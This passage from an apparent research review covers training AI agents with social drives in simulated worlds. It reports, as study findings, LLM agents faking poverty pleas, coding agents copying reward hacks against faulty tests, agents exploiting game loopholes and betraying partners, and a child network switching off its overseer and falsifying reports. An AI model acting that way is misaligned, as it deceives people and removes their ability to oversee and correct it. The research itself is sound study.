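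Automatic adjustment complicates a test of drives in the same way an adaptive caregiver does. If a drive makes an agent follow the expert more closely, that agent will soon be in harder worlds than its twin without the drive. A researcher could record the settings one twin received and give the other the same sequence, which is much easier than replaying a caregiver.

### Agents that set each other harder problems

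In an autocurriculum, learning agents create a sequence of new challenges for one another, which under some conditions keep getting harder. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with a solitary version of Go. A player who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible soon discovers that lining the edge of the board is best, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent placing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia. Rivals can keep supplying interesting environments, while researchers who build every challenge by hand run out of them, which Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

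The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with boxes and ramps that they can move and lock. The hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of it. Although nobody rewarded the agents for touching the objects, they went through six stages:

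1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Another 10 million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there first.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
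6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The designers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. An agent could ride a box only because it could push itself along while holding the box it stood on. With the standard settings, reaching the fourth stage took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours of computing. At one step per second, that would be about a thousand years of experience, divided into four-minute episodes.

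Despite this enormous amount of practice, the agents' skills transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object. On three, the hide-and-seek agents had a modest advantage over both an untrained network and an agent trained to explore. On a shelter-building task, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained network, even though the hiders had practised building shelters. A candidate drive might likewise produce impressive teamwork in a game but little that carries over to life outside it.

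The teamwork itself is not evidence of a social drive, because everyone on a team gets the same reward and an agent never gives anything up by helping a teammate.

### Worlds written by programs and language models

Bhoopchand and colleagues' program could only vary settings that someone had chosen in advance. Recent methods let a language model write the world as code. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) applied this to Craftax, a survival game with monsters and underground levels. They built on a 2025 method that could generate new, learnable worlds one at a time, and tried to arrange such worlds in a useful order. Their program picks a level that the agent completes at least half the time, but whose existing variants it completes less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives the agent's results and writes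 another variant. Agents trained this way scored 17% higher on average in the full game than agents trained by the best alternative, and sometimes won late battles that agents trained by other methods never won.

At first, agents ignored the goals of the generated levels because collecting food and materials earned easy points. Mitsides and colleagues had to reward reaching the goal with a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average score in the full game. A generated lesson in helping might fail in the same way if the agent could earn more by gathering apples.

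Two other methods leave more of the design to language models. In *SPADE* (2026), the model that writes the environments is trained to design useful ones, and can in principle write any world that fits in a Python program. In *COvolve* (2026), one model writes increasingly hard environments and another writes programs to solve them. Both methods automate the design of a learner's obstacles, rules and goals, but not yet its social life.

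*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generates social dilemmas by adapting two Melting Pot games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, and hiding the rules. In its version of Clean Up, players must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Its version of Commons Harvest has 60,466,176. The rules stay the same for five trials, so players can learn from experience. The relationships between players vary much less than the rules, because each game still has five players of equal standing who share one resource. The published tests use language models, and Guo and colleagues consider training learning agents in these worlds an open challenge.

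*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) comes closest to generating social situations. A language model receives a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and invents or alters games to give players an opportunity for it. In one kind of game, a trusting partner keeps to a spoken agreement, so the player can build up credibility and then break its word. Five language models, told to play to win, attempted cooperation in 79.6% of the episodes designed for it, betrayal in 49.7% and exploitation of loopholes in 30.3%. These rates also reflect how tempting each game was, so they can't be used to rank the models' inclinations. Where Gu and colleagues had a matching game without the temptation for comparison, their changes raised attempts by 10.9% on average.

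Two results matter for generating a childhood this way. Only 25.7% of the newly invented designs became valid tests. Human reviewers found fully scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 episodes, and opponents that combined scripts with a language model realistic in 29 of 30. The same combination might make a better simulated caregiver than a script alone. But *Fig* tests finished models in separate games, and none of these methods yet generates a caregiver or a friendship that lasts from one game to the next.

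### Worlds that a network imagines

A learned world model replaces the game engine with a neural network that predicts what each player will see next from the players' actions. *Gamma-World* (2026) generates scenes of movement, mining, combat and building for two or four players. *WorldCast* (2026) handles up to 16 players and keeps image quality stable for an hour, and *SWAM* (2026) keeps play consistent for ten minutes.

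A simulated childhood also needs people and places to stay consistent after they have been out of sight. *OverSeer* (2026) reports that when two players lost sight of each other and met again, earlier multi-agent models restored the partner or the scene correctly in at most 12.5% of episodes. Its model, which adds fixed camera views as a record of the shared world, did so in 38–60%. In a separation test like the Strange Situation, an infant might therefore be reunited with a caregiver whose appearance had changed, and a researcher could infer nothing about attachment from its failure to seek comfort.

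Errors about who did what could be just as serious. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a model can attribute an action to the wrong player or ignore one player's actions. An agent that comforts a companion might then see the companion keep crying and learn that comforting doesn't help.

Speed is another obstacle. *Gamma-World* produces 24 frames a second, about the rate of ordinary video. At that speed, simulating a child's first 21,000 waking hours would take 2.4 years. For now, having a language model write code for an ordinary game engine looks like the better way to generate a long upbringing, because the engine stores everyone's location and can run faster than real time.

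### Softmax and organic alignment

The company Softmax hopes that agents will learn to care about a common good by living together. Softmax's *Align to flourish* calls this "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI follows a person or a set of rules. It argues that obedience fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than whoever is in charge. Softmax plans to train small groups of agents to align with each other, combine these into larger groups, and repeat until the agents can align with people in the same way.

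Its open-source platform, Metta AI, is a grid world in which agents harvest diamonds, turn them into energy and spend the energy to earn rewards. They can share, raise shields, or attack others to freeze them and take their resources. Each pair of agents can have a kinship score, and a reward-sharing mechanism imitates family bonds. The project's documentation lists choosing mates as a future plan.

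These descriptions set out aims and tools, but they don't report an experiment in which agents came to share a group's goals, or a comparison with agents that lacked the kinship rewards. Softmax's *Essays and research* mostly lists essays, along with an April 2026 piece on teaching AI to "supercooperate". Evidence that organic alignment works would have to come from what agents have learned on the platform, not from what it can simulate.

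As in the experiments by Rosseau and colleagues, cooperation between relatives would result largely from the kinship rewards. How agents treat strangers is a more interesting question, and Metta's documentation predicts that they will compete. Softmax's comparison with a body also depends on kinship. Nearly all of a body's cells descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is close to 1, while people and AI systems have no such kinship. Even in bodies, cooperation sometimes fails, and Leibo and colleagues give cancer as the example.

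### Watching or being taught

Whether a simulated child needs teachers depends partly on how real children learn. Byrnes thinks they learn mainly by watching. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who concludes in *The Anthropology of Childhood* that adults seldom teach children survival skills directly, and that when they do instruct children, it is mostly to manage their behaviour. Byrnes suspects that people in Western industrialised countries overestimate how much explicit teaching children need. He considers watching active, because a child can choose what to attend to, guess what will happen next and practise alone afterwards.

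*Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* supports part of this view. Children in all cultures imitate people who aren't trying to teach them, but what, whom and when they imitate can change with circumstances. Accounts that stress interaction give the adult a larger role. Vygotsky, Tomasello and Bruner argue that a child gets further because a partner shares its attention or helps with the hard parts. Tomasello's and Bruner's work inspired the SocialAI School.

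The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lancy's evidence is only about instruction. BaYaka adults and older children who seldom explain anything still respond to nearly every cry, and a parent can make a task easier without giving a lesson. A designer could therefore accept all of Lancy's findings and still need to include responsive caregivers.

If watching is enough, a designer should build a busy village where competent adults work in plain view, know things the child does not, and give it time to practise. Recordings could provide much of this, and Byrnes suggests labelling the people in them by whether they deserve admiration. If interaction is essential, the designer has to provide caregivers who notice what the child is doing and respond to it.

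DeepMind's agents learned routes by watching an expert who didn't try to teach them, and they could even follow a recording of a person. This supports learning by watching, at least for skills, although a program also adjusted the difficulty, as a teacher might. Desires may be different, because a person in a recording can't approve or disapprove of what the viewer does. An agent raised on videos might learn whom to admire without learning how to please them. Researchers could test this by raising some agents with Approval Reward on recordings alone, some on live company alone, and some on recordings plus a few hours of live company, then comparing how they all behave with the same unfamiliar people.

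### Competition as a teacher

Agents can learn from rivalry to exploit others as readily as to look after them. Leibo and colleagues recount a theory that human intelligence grew because people had to manipulate others in their group to gain rank. In this theory, each increase in cunning made the next one necessary. They also describe a gentler possibility, in which groups punished aggressive members, people became more tolerant of those outside the family, and better communication made it easier to agree on whom to punish. Even then, enforcing the rules is a burden that everyone would prefer to leave to others.

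Which of these happens in a simulation depends on what the world rewards. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is always the other's loss, so agents never benefit from mercy. The agents also learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. A world that keeps getting harder gives agents more practice at whatever works, including cheating. Agents that copy successful neighbours can then spread the habit, as happens among agents built on language models.

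In the *OpenSocialJax* games, a model's behavior can depend on which models it plays with. In the river game, teams of five copies of the same model generally left the cleaning to fewer and fewer players as the trials went on. When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped, and it earned much less than it had among its own copies. It may have done this out of self-interest rather than kindness, because it too would have had no apples without a clean river. In the orchard game, the same model limited its picking when it played with copies of itself, but stopped doing so among models that stripped the trees. It explained in its notes that any apples it saved mostly went to the others.

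If harder worlds are meant to exercise an agent's care for its companions, they should make caring harder as well as competing. The companions could have needs that are harder to recognise, or several could need help at once. The program that adjusts the difficulty could track both the agent's score and how well its companions are doing, so that the agent cannot advance by robbing them. This would change the worlds the agent meets but not its reward function.

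## Worlds populated by language models

Scripted characters repeat themselves, and characters trained in a small simulated world learn only about that world. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave, so researchers have begun to use them to run characters in simulated worlds. Some have used a language model to teach a separate learner that starts out knowing nothing.

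### Persona, memory, reflection and referee

A language model continues text, and it knows nothing about yesterday unless something puts yesterday into its prompt. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a design that many later worlds have adapted. Their town had 25 characters. Each began with a persona, which was a paragraph about its job, habits and relationships. A program then logged everything the character perceived, did or thought in a "memory stream". Before each decision it retrieved the memories with the highest score, where

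score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each part rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour since the character last recalled the memory. The language model itself rates importance, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how closely the memory's text resembles the current situation. The retrieved memories go into the prompt, and the model writes what the character does next.

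The model also wrote down general conclusions from recent memories two or three times a simulated day, a process Park and colleagues call reflection. Reflection affected relationships. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, one character named the neighbour he passed most often if he lacked reflection, but someone who shared his interest in research if he had it.

The formula would matter for a caregiver that has to run for years. A memory that the caregiver has not recalled for two months keeps less than a thousandth of its recency (0.995 to the power of 1,440, the number of hours). After that, the caregiver recalls an infant's early illness only if it is relevant or the model rated it as important. Simpler worlds can do without the formula. *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents cooperate under pressure to survive, uses plain logs of past actions as memory.

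Concordia, a toolkit from Google DeepMind, adds a referee called the "game master", which also runs on a language model. According to *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), each character describes in English what it is trying to do, and the game master decides what happens and tells each character what it can observe. The game master also tracks quantities such as money, and can refuse a purchase that a character cannot afford. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which researchers assemble the characters and the game master from interchangeable components. Some components can be ordinary code. For example, a hunger component could count the calories a character has eaten, so that its hunger would not depend on what the model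 writes.

Concordia's characters have no reward function by default. They choose actions by answering what a person like them would do in such a situation. A researcher can instruct a character to act compassionately by describing it as compassionate, but this doesn't give it a social drive. An experiment that tests a drive should therefore use these characters as part of the environment and a separate learner as the agent under test.

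### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, report on five simulated worlds where agents run by language models lived together for 15 days of real time. They work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation, so the results also advertise its product. The worlds differed only in the language model behind the agents. Each had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which ranged from writing a diary to setting fire to a building. Agents died if they ran out of energy. They could pass laws at a town hall with 70% of the vote, and the initial rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives some of the crime totals.

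| Model | Alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after seven days | 2 | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 237 | 7 |

The last column is the most relevant to social drives. In the Claude world, which had no crime, agents told their neighbours they had no credits left and would shut down without help, although the ledger showed they had credits to spend. A learner with Sympathy Reward would be an easy target in such a village. It might also learn that pleas for help are usually false, and then ignore a real one. Researchers who use these characters as companions should check their pleas against their recorded needs, as Akkil and colleagues did.

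In the mixed world, Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok-only world. Claude agents went from no offences to three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. Three offences are weak evidence for this, and the larger change among the Grok agents could also have occurred because they had fewer violent neighbours to retaliate against. The paper attributes their restraint to a "low-violation majority" but later describes the same neighbours as a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the offences.

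The figures come from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs were similar in general character but produced different numbers. They used cheaper models from each company's range, so the table does not rank the companies' best systems.

### How a cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that such agents copy their peers. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated anyway. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

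Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. Both seem to contribute. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, although it showed them no method. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

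Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, without labelling any work as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a competing OpenAI model, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

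In a simulated village, one character's chance misdeed could change how everyone treats the learner. Two learners with the same drive might grow up in different villages, one in an honest village and the other in a dishonest one, so a researcher needs to test each drive with many learners and in many villages.

The habit of cheating mostly did not carry over to a fresh agent. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting a misbehaving villager from its notes might therefore restore its good conduct while preserving some of what it knows about the child.

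### Teaching a learner that starts from nothing

*Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (2021) proposed pairing a teacher model, in the role of a caregiver, with a student model in the role of a child. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, carried out such an experiment with a student whose network started from random settings. The student received the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sentence and tried to finish it. A trained teacher then finished the same sentence, and the student learned from both versions. The reward was

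*r* = log(*n*′ / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training steps so far and *n*′ is the step at which a typical model would write that well. Writing at the level of step 5,000 earns a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000. This resembles a parent who delights in a toddler's first words but would worry about hearing nothing better from a ten-year-old.

Lessons alternated with ordinary training on text. On one set of common words, the student was halfway to its final level after about 130 steps, compared with 870 for a student without a teacher. The advantage was smaller when averaged over stricter levels of mastery, with roughly 890 steps for the student with a teacher and 1,500 for the one without. Students that saw only the teacher's versions learned faster than students that had only their own attempts, and having both usually worked best.

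Later attempts at conversation have gone less well. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, had a large model rewrite the replies of a student model trained on 100 million words. One such student, when asked what it liked to do in summer, had repeated the question and rambled about winter. Training on the rewritten replies made the student more grammatical and coherent, but adapting the teacher's language to the student's level added little. Students trained on fewer words could hardly keep a conversation going. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that a model trained only on conversations between children and caregivers predicted realistic replies better than a standard model, but that dialogue alone was not enough to make it communicative.

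These students belong to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The contest had a separate track for learning by interaction, but Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in that track beat the best models trained on text alone. They have merged the track into the main ones. For language at least, a responsive teacher has not yet proved better than good reading material, which fits Byrnes's view that most learning comes from watching.

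In *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a language model reviews a robot's proposed action at every step and either approves it or substitutes a better one. Reinforcement learners usually partner with copies of themselves. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) considers using language models as stand-ins for these learners' human teammates, and notes that nobody had established how reliable such stand-ins are.

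All these partners provide words, corrections or company at work. An infant also needs someone to feed and comfort it, and success at teaching sentences is little evidence that a partner can do either.

### Speed, cost and bodies

*Reinforced Agent* (2026) measured an average of 1.27 seconds for a single language model call. The small learner in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained with its partners for 15 million steps. If a language model had chosen each partner's move at that speed, one call after another, the training would have taken 220 days. The learner practised in 256 kitchens at once, which would cut the time to 21 hours if the calls could also run in parallel.

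A single long childhood cannot be split up in this way. With one call per simulated second, a child's first 21,000 waking hours would take three years, which is slower than real time. With one call per simulated minute, they would take less than three weeks. A sensible design would use ordinary code for routine movements and the language model only for deciding what to do next.

Slow responses from a language model can also distort the infant's upbringing. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) models an embodied agent that stands still while its language model computes and the world around it keeps changing. If an infant's world ran 1,000 times as fast as real time and did not pause for the model, a caregiver whose model took 1.27 seconds to answer would respond to each cry after 21 simulated minutes. BaYaka caregivers usually respond within 25 seconds. In the attachment model of Cittern and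 colleagues, infants with unresponsive caregivers learned to stay away from them. A researcher could mistakenly attribute such avoidance to the drive when slow computing had caused it.

Money is the other constraint. Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars simulating 25 characters for two days, or at least $40 per character per day. At that price, simulating one caregiver for five years would cost over $70,000. Prices have since fallen steeply, but a proper test requires simulating many childhoods. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still called it prohibitively slow and expensive to involve language models directly in retraining a learner on complex tasks.

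A caregiver also has to act physically. The sentence "she picks up the baby" exerts no force, and a learner that knows no English gets nothing from a game master's description of the action. One solution would be to let the language model choose among recorded holds like those of Vaculinova and Hoffmann, which produce touch and a view of the caregiver. The model could then choose a hold in response to the infant, but the recorded movement would not adjust to the infant. Characters that know the world through text also make odd mistakes. In Park and colleagues' town, some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do.

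### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

A hundred people ranked the interview answers of characters in *Generative Agents* as more believable than answers that human crowdworkers had written in the same roles. But a character can be believable without behaving as a real person would, and these characters were too agreeable. The one who organised a party received many suggestions that did not suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading, and rarely refused. She eventually described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness came from the training that makes language models polite and helpful.

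Closer comparisons with real people have had mixed results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Answering a survey is very different from looking after a child, however. In a 2025 review of such simulations, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues listed excessive agreement and too little diversity among the main obstacles. *Generative agent-based modeling* adds that language models may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience, and that a good match on one research question does not guarantee a match on another.

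Emergence World shows signs of both problems, although it had no human group for comparison. Agents in the Claude world cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals. They could describe their relationships with 20 labels, such as rival or best friend, but used only five. Agents in the mixed world, which combined models from several companies, used twelve and were much more divided in their votes. Mixing models may therefore be an easy way to add variety, though the mixed world also had 237 crimes.

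An overly agreeable caregiver could hide a working drive. Suppose a learner has Approval Reward, gains 1 point from praise, and loses 0.3 points when it shares food. A discerning caregiver praises it 90% of the time when it shares and 20% of the time when it refuses, so sharing brings 0.7 points more praise on average, which outweighs the loss. An indulgent caregiver praises it 95% of the time when it shares and 80% of the time when it refuses. Sharing then brings only 0.15 points more, so the learner keeps its food even though its drive is the same.

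A caregiver may also start out discerning and become indulgent, just as the party organiser's interests drifted towards those of her guests. One safeguard is to repeat the persona in every prompt, which the course notes in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describe as standard practice. A researcher could also copy the caregiver at intervals, ask each copy the same questions and then delete it. Comparing the answers would reveal any drift, and the original caregiver would have no memory of the interviews.

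### The circularity problem

If a learner with a candidate drive grows up among these characters and becomes kind, its kindness may come from the drive or from the characters, which run on models trained on countless human stories, sermons and parenting manuals. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), large models train on about 10 trillion words, while most children encounter at most 100 million by the age of 12. The characters' models have therefore taken in roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child, much of it about how people ought to behave. If the learner picked up its kindness from the characters, the experiment would have recovered human norms that the researcher had unknowingly put in.

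Ma and colleagues found this influence on a small scale, with the teacher's choice of words affecting which words the student learned efficiently. The BabyLM rules partly guard against the problem by counting a teacher's words towards the student's limit of 100 million and barring the student from seeing the teacher's internal probabilities for each word. But the rules don't restrict the content a teacher passes on, and a few thousand words would be enough to convey that sharing is good.

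Removing language altogether would help more. The caregiver could still use a language model to decide whether to feed, hold or ignore the infant, but the infant would receive only the food and the touch. A caregiver that is warmer after the infant shares would still teach a human norm through its actions.

A twin without the drive remains the basic control, since it hears the same sermons. If the companions persuade both twins to share nearly all the time, though, the comparison has no room to show what the drive adds. A researcher could then change what the village preaches:

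| Learner | Village that praises sharing | Village that praises hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| No social drive, copies its neighbours | shares | hoards |
| Sympathy Reward | shares | still has a reason to share |
| Approval Reward | shares | hoards |

Only the second village separates sympathy from copying, but it does not separate copying from Approval Reward, because both lead the learner to follow the village's norm. To separate those two, the researcher could gradually increase what the learner gives up by following the norm. The learner with the drive should keep following it after its twin has stopped, because stopping would mean losing approval.

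This would work only if the villagers stayed in character. A polite language model playing a miser may still praise a generous child, so the researcher should count the praise each village actually gave.

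## Worlds in which one agent gains power over others

Neighbours in a simulated village can praise a learner, refuse to trade with it or shut it out. An AI far more capable than people would not depend on their approval, trade or company. Researchers therefore need worlds in which one agent becomes far more powerful than the rest, to test whether a social drive would still protect people from such an AI.

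### Why equals make a weak test

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by helping its neighbour, who gains 3, and that a neighbour who gets no help retaliates, so that the agent loses an expected 4 points. A selfish agent helps because it would rather lose 1 point than 4. An agent with a social drive of strength *w* = 0.5 also helps, so an observer cannot tell the two apart. If the neighbour becomes too weak to retaliate, the selfish agent stops helping, but the social agent continues because it values the neighbour's gain at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point it loses.

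A more powerful agent may also give up more by helping, because it could do more with the same time. If the same help comes to mean giving up 2 points, the agent with the drive also stops helping, even though its drive is as strong as before. A test should therefore vary the others' ability to retaliate separately from how much the helper gives up.

### Does restraint depend on being caught?

Approval Reward is the more doubtful of Byrnes's two candidate drives here, because it concerns what others think. In 2026 he set out the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

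When Byrnes is tempted to lie, the pessimist argues, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, and he imagines this only because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A superhuman AI could find lies that no one could conceivably expose, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among agents of comparable power, who can catch and shame each other. An AI that wanted admiration might even get it by altering people's minds.

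The optimist replies that the drive also produces pride, which needs no real audience. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character into liking them. Byrnes also dreads being caught in a lie that the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. If he were driven by fear of disapproval, the disagreement would bother him more than being caught in the lie.

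The pessimist suggests that pride must be regularly renewed by real approval, since people start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Perhaps designers could change whatever makes this renewal necessary, but the pessimist doubts it because of the earlier dilemma over whether to freeze an agent's desires or let them keep updating.

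Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain set-ups. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the agent already enjoys. For example, an agent that hates being confused may come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. Pride that comes from seeking a particular person's approval is more likely to become a wish to seem honest to that person.

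The arguments lead to different predictions for a simulation. If restraint depends on the risk of exposure, it should fall as soon as that risk does. If pride has to be renewed, restraint should hold at first and weaken the longer the agent goes without equals. If the optimist is right, restraint should last. To tell the last two apart, the agent must live and keep learning for a long time after it gains power.

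### Cannell's final choice

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes the most ambitious design for such a test. A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Agents grow up in a harsh fantasy world, where they cooperate and compete to survive. Magic replaces technology, so that a clever agent can discover the equivalent of a nuclear weapon. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to choose how the story ends. It can give up its own life to resurrect all the others and permanently empower them, or it can rule the world forever to their detriment, without resurrecting anyone.

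These agents would start out selfish, seeking knowledge and "empowerment", roughly the ability to influence the future. Cannell thinks an agent without such drives learns too little. As an agent grows up, it learns to predict what others want. A crude detector, like the gosling's, then helps find the part of its network that represents other agents' interests and connects that part to its reward, so that concern for others gradually replaces the selfish drives. If this happens too early, the agent may understand others poorly, and if it happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell therefore expects scores to fluctuate during childhood and wants many evaluations before the final one.

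One kind of score would come from randomly selected panels of human judges. They would watch agents in situations where the agents' interests conflict with others', read the agents' thoughts, and rate how well the agents served the others. Researchers would combine the ratings and train narrow AI systems to predict them, which would allow far more scoring. The agents would never learn their ratings, so they could not learn to please the judges.

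For the other score, researchers would run several worlds in parallel, copy everyone but the winner (including the dead) out of each world at the end, and let them choose which winner's world to return to. Cannell likens this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an economic method that measures a decision by how much better or worse off it leaves everyone else.

Unlike outside judges, the losers have a stake in the answer. But their choice only ranks the winners against each other, so if all the winners were tyrants, the mildest would rank first. Including a world that nobody took over would provide a baseline. A winner might also have changed what its subjects want, as in the pessimist's example, so the choices of agents who died before it came to power would be more trustworthy.

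The final decision is also hard to interpret without knowing how many others it affects. Suppose resurrection is worth one life to each of *N* others, and surviving with absolute power is worth *k* lives to the winner. An agent that gives the others' gains a weight of *w* relative to its own, and adds them up, gives up its life when *wN* > *k*. If *k* is 10 and there are 1,000 others, any *w* above 0.01 is enough, but with ten others *w* would have to exceed 1. The same agent could therefore give up its life for a large population but not for a small one. Running the ending with different numbers of others would show roughly how many it takes for the agent to give up its life, which a single choice does not show.

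### Hinton's appeal to maternal care

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects any capable agent to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and doubts that people could dominate such a system for long. The only model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", as Rogelberg reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). He added that most AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

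At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called this the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) raises a similar concern, warning that powerful AI carers could make people passive by spoiling them. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, it describes good caregiving as supporting the recipient's developing agency. It also points out that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels, for example, care about their business.

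Hinton himself has questioned whether the drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The comparison with mothers gives little reason to expect that it would, because people and AI systems lack the kinship that lets parental care evolve.

### An experiment with growing temptation

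*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a version of the idea in which the AI starts as the child. A "mother" network raises a "child" network in a small world where people get thirsty. The child can bring someone water, which earns 3 points in thanks, or continue its own task. It has two steps to answer a request. While the mother is present, she blocks harmful actions and performs the correct ones herself. Then she leaves, and the child's own task becomes more and more rewarding.

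Balogh compared several ways of making harm unattractive. With a penalty of *c* points for harm, the child prefers its own task once that task is worth more than 3 + *c* points. A penalty of 10 fails above 13 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small fraction also fails if the reward is large enough. A one-off reward of 36 is enough to defeat a fraction of 0.5, and a reward of 3,391 is enough to defeat a fraction of 0.01.

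The mechanism that kept harm low was a veto. A separate part of the child, which learns only from what happens to other people, decides which actions are allowed, and the child chooses among those based on its own reward. Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60 after the mother had left, and in all five runs harm stayed at about 0.012 events per step, the minimum possible in that world. In another test, a child without this part let 0.354 requests lapse per step.

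A social drive that adds a fixed amount to the reward works like the penalty, so a large enough temptation will always outweigh it. Balogh's result is evidence that a protected rule can survive temptation, but not that a drive can. The rule also did not protect the mother. When the child could switch her off, doing so earned it more reward once its own task was worth more than about 3.7 points, and at 6 points it often switched her off.

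The result was clearer for unseen neglect, which Balogh tested by adding a "hide" action. Hiding gave as much reward as a faster version of the child's own task, and it falsified the record of what happened to the person waiting. A child that had learned from reports hid at almost every step, causing 0.264 harmful events per step, none of which were reported. A child that learned from people's actual condition never hid when somebody would suffer for it. This worked only because the child could falsify the report but not the person's condition.

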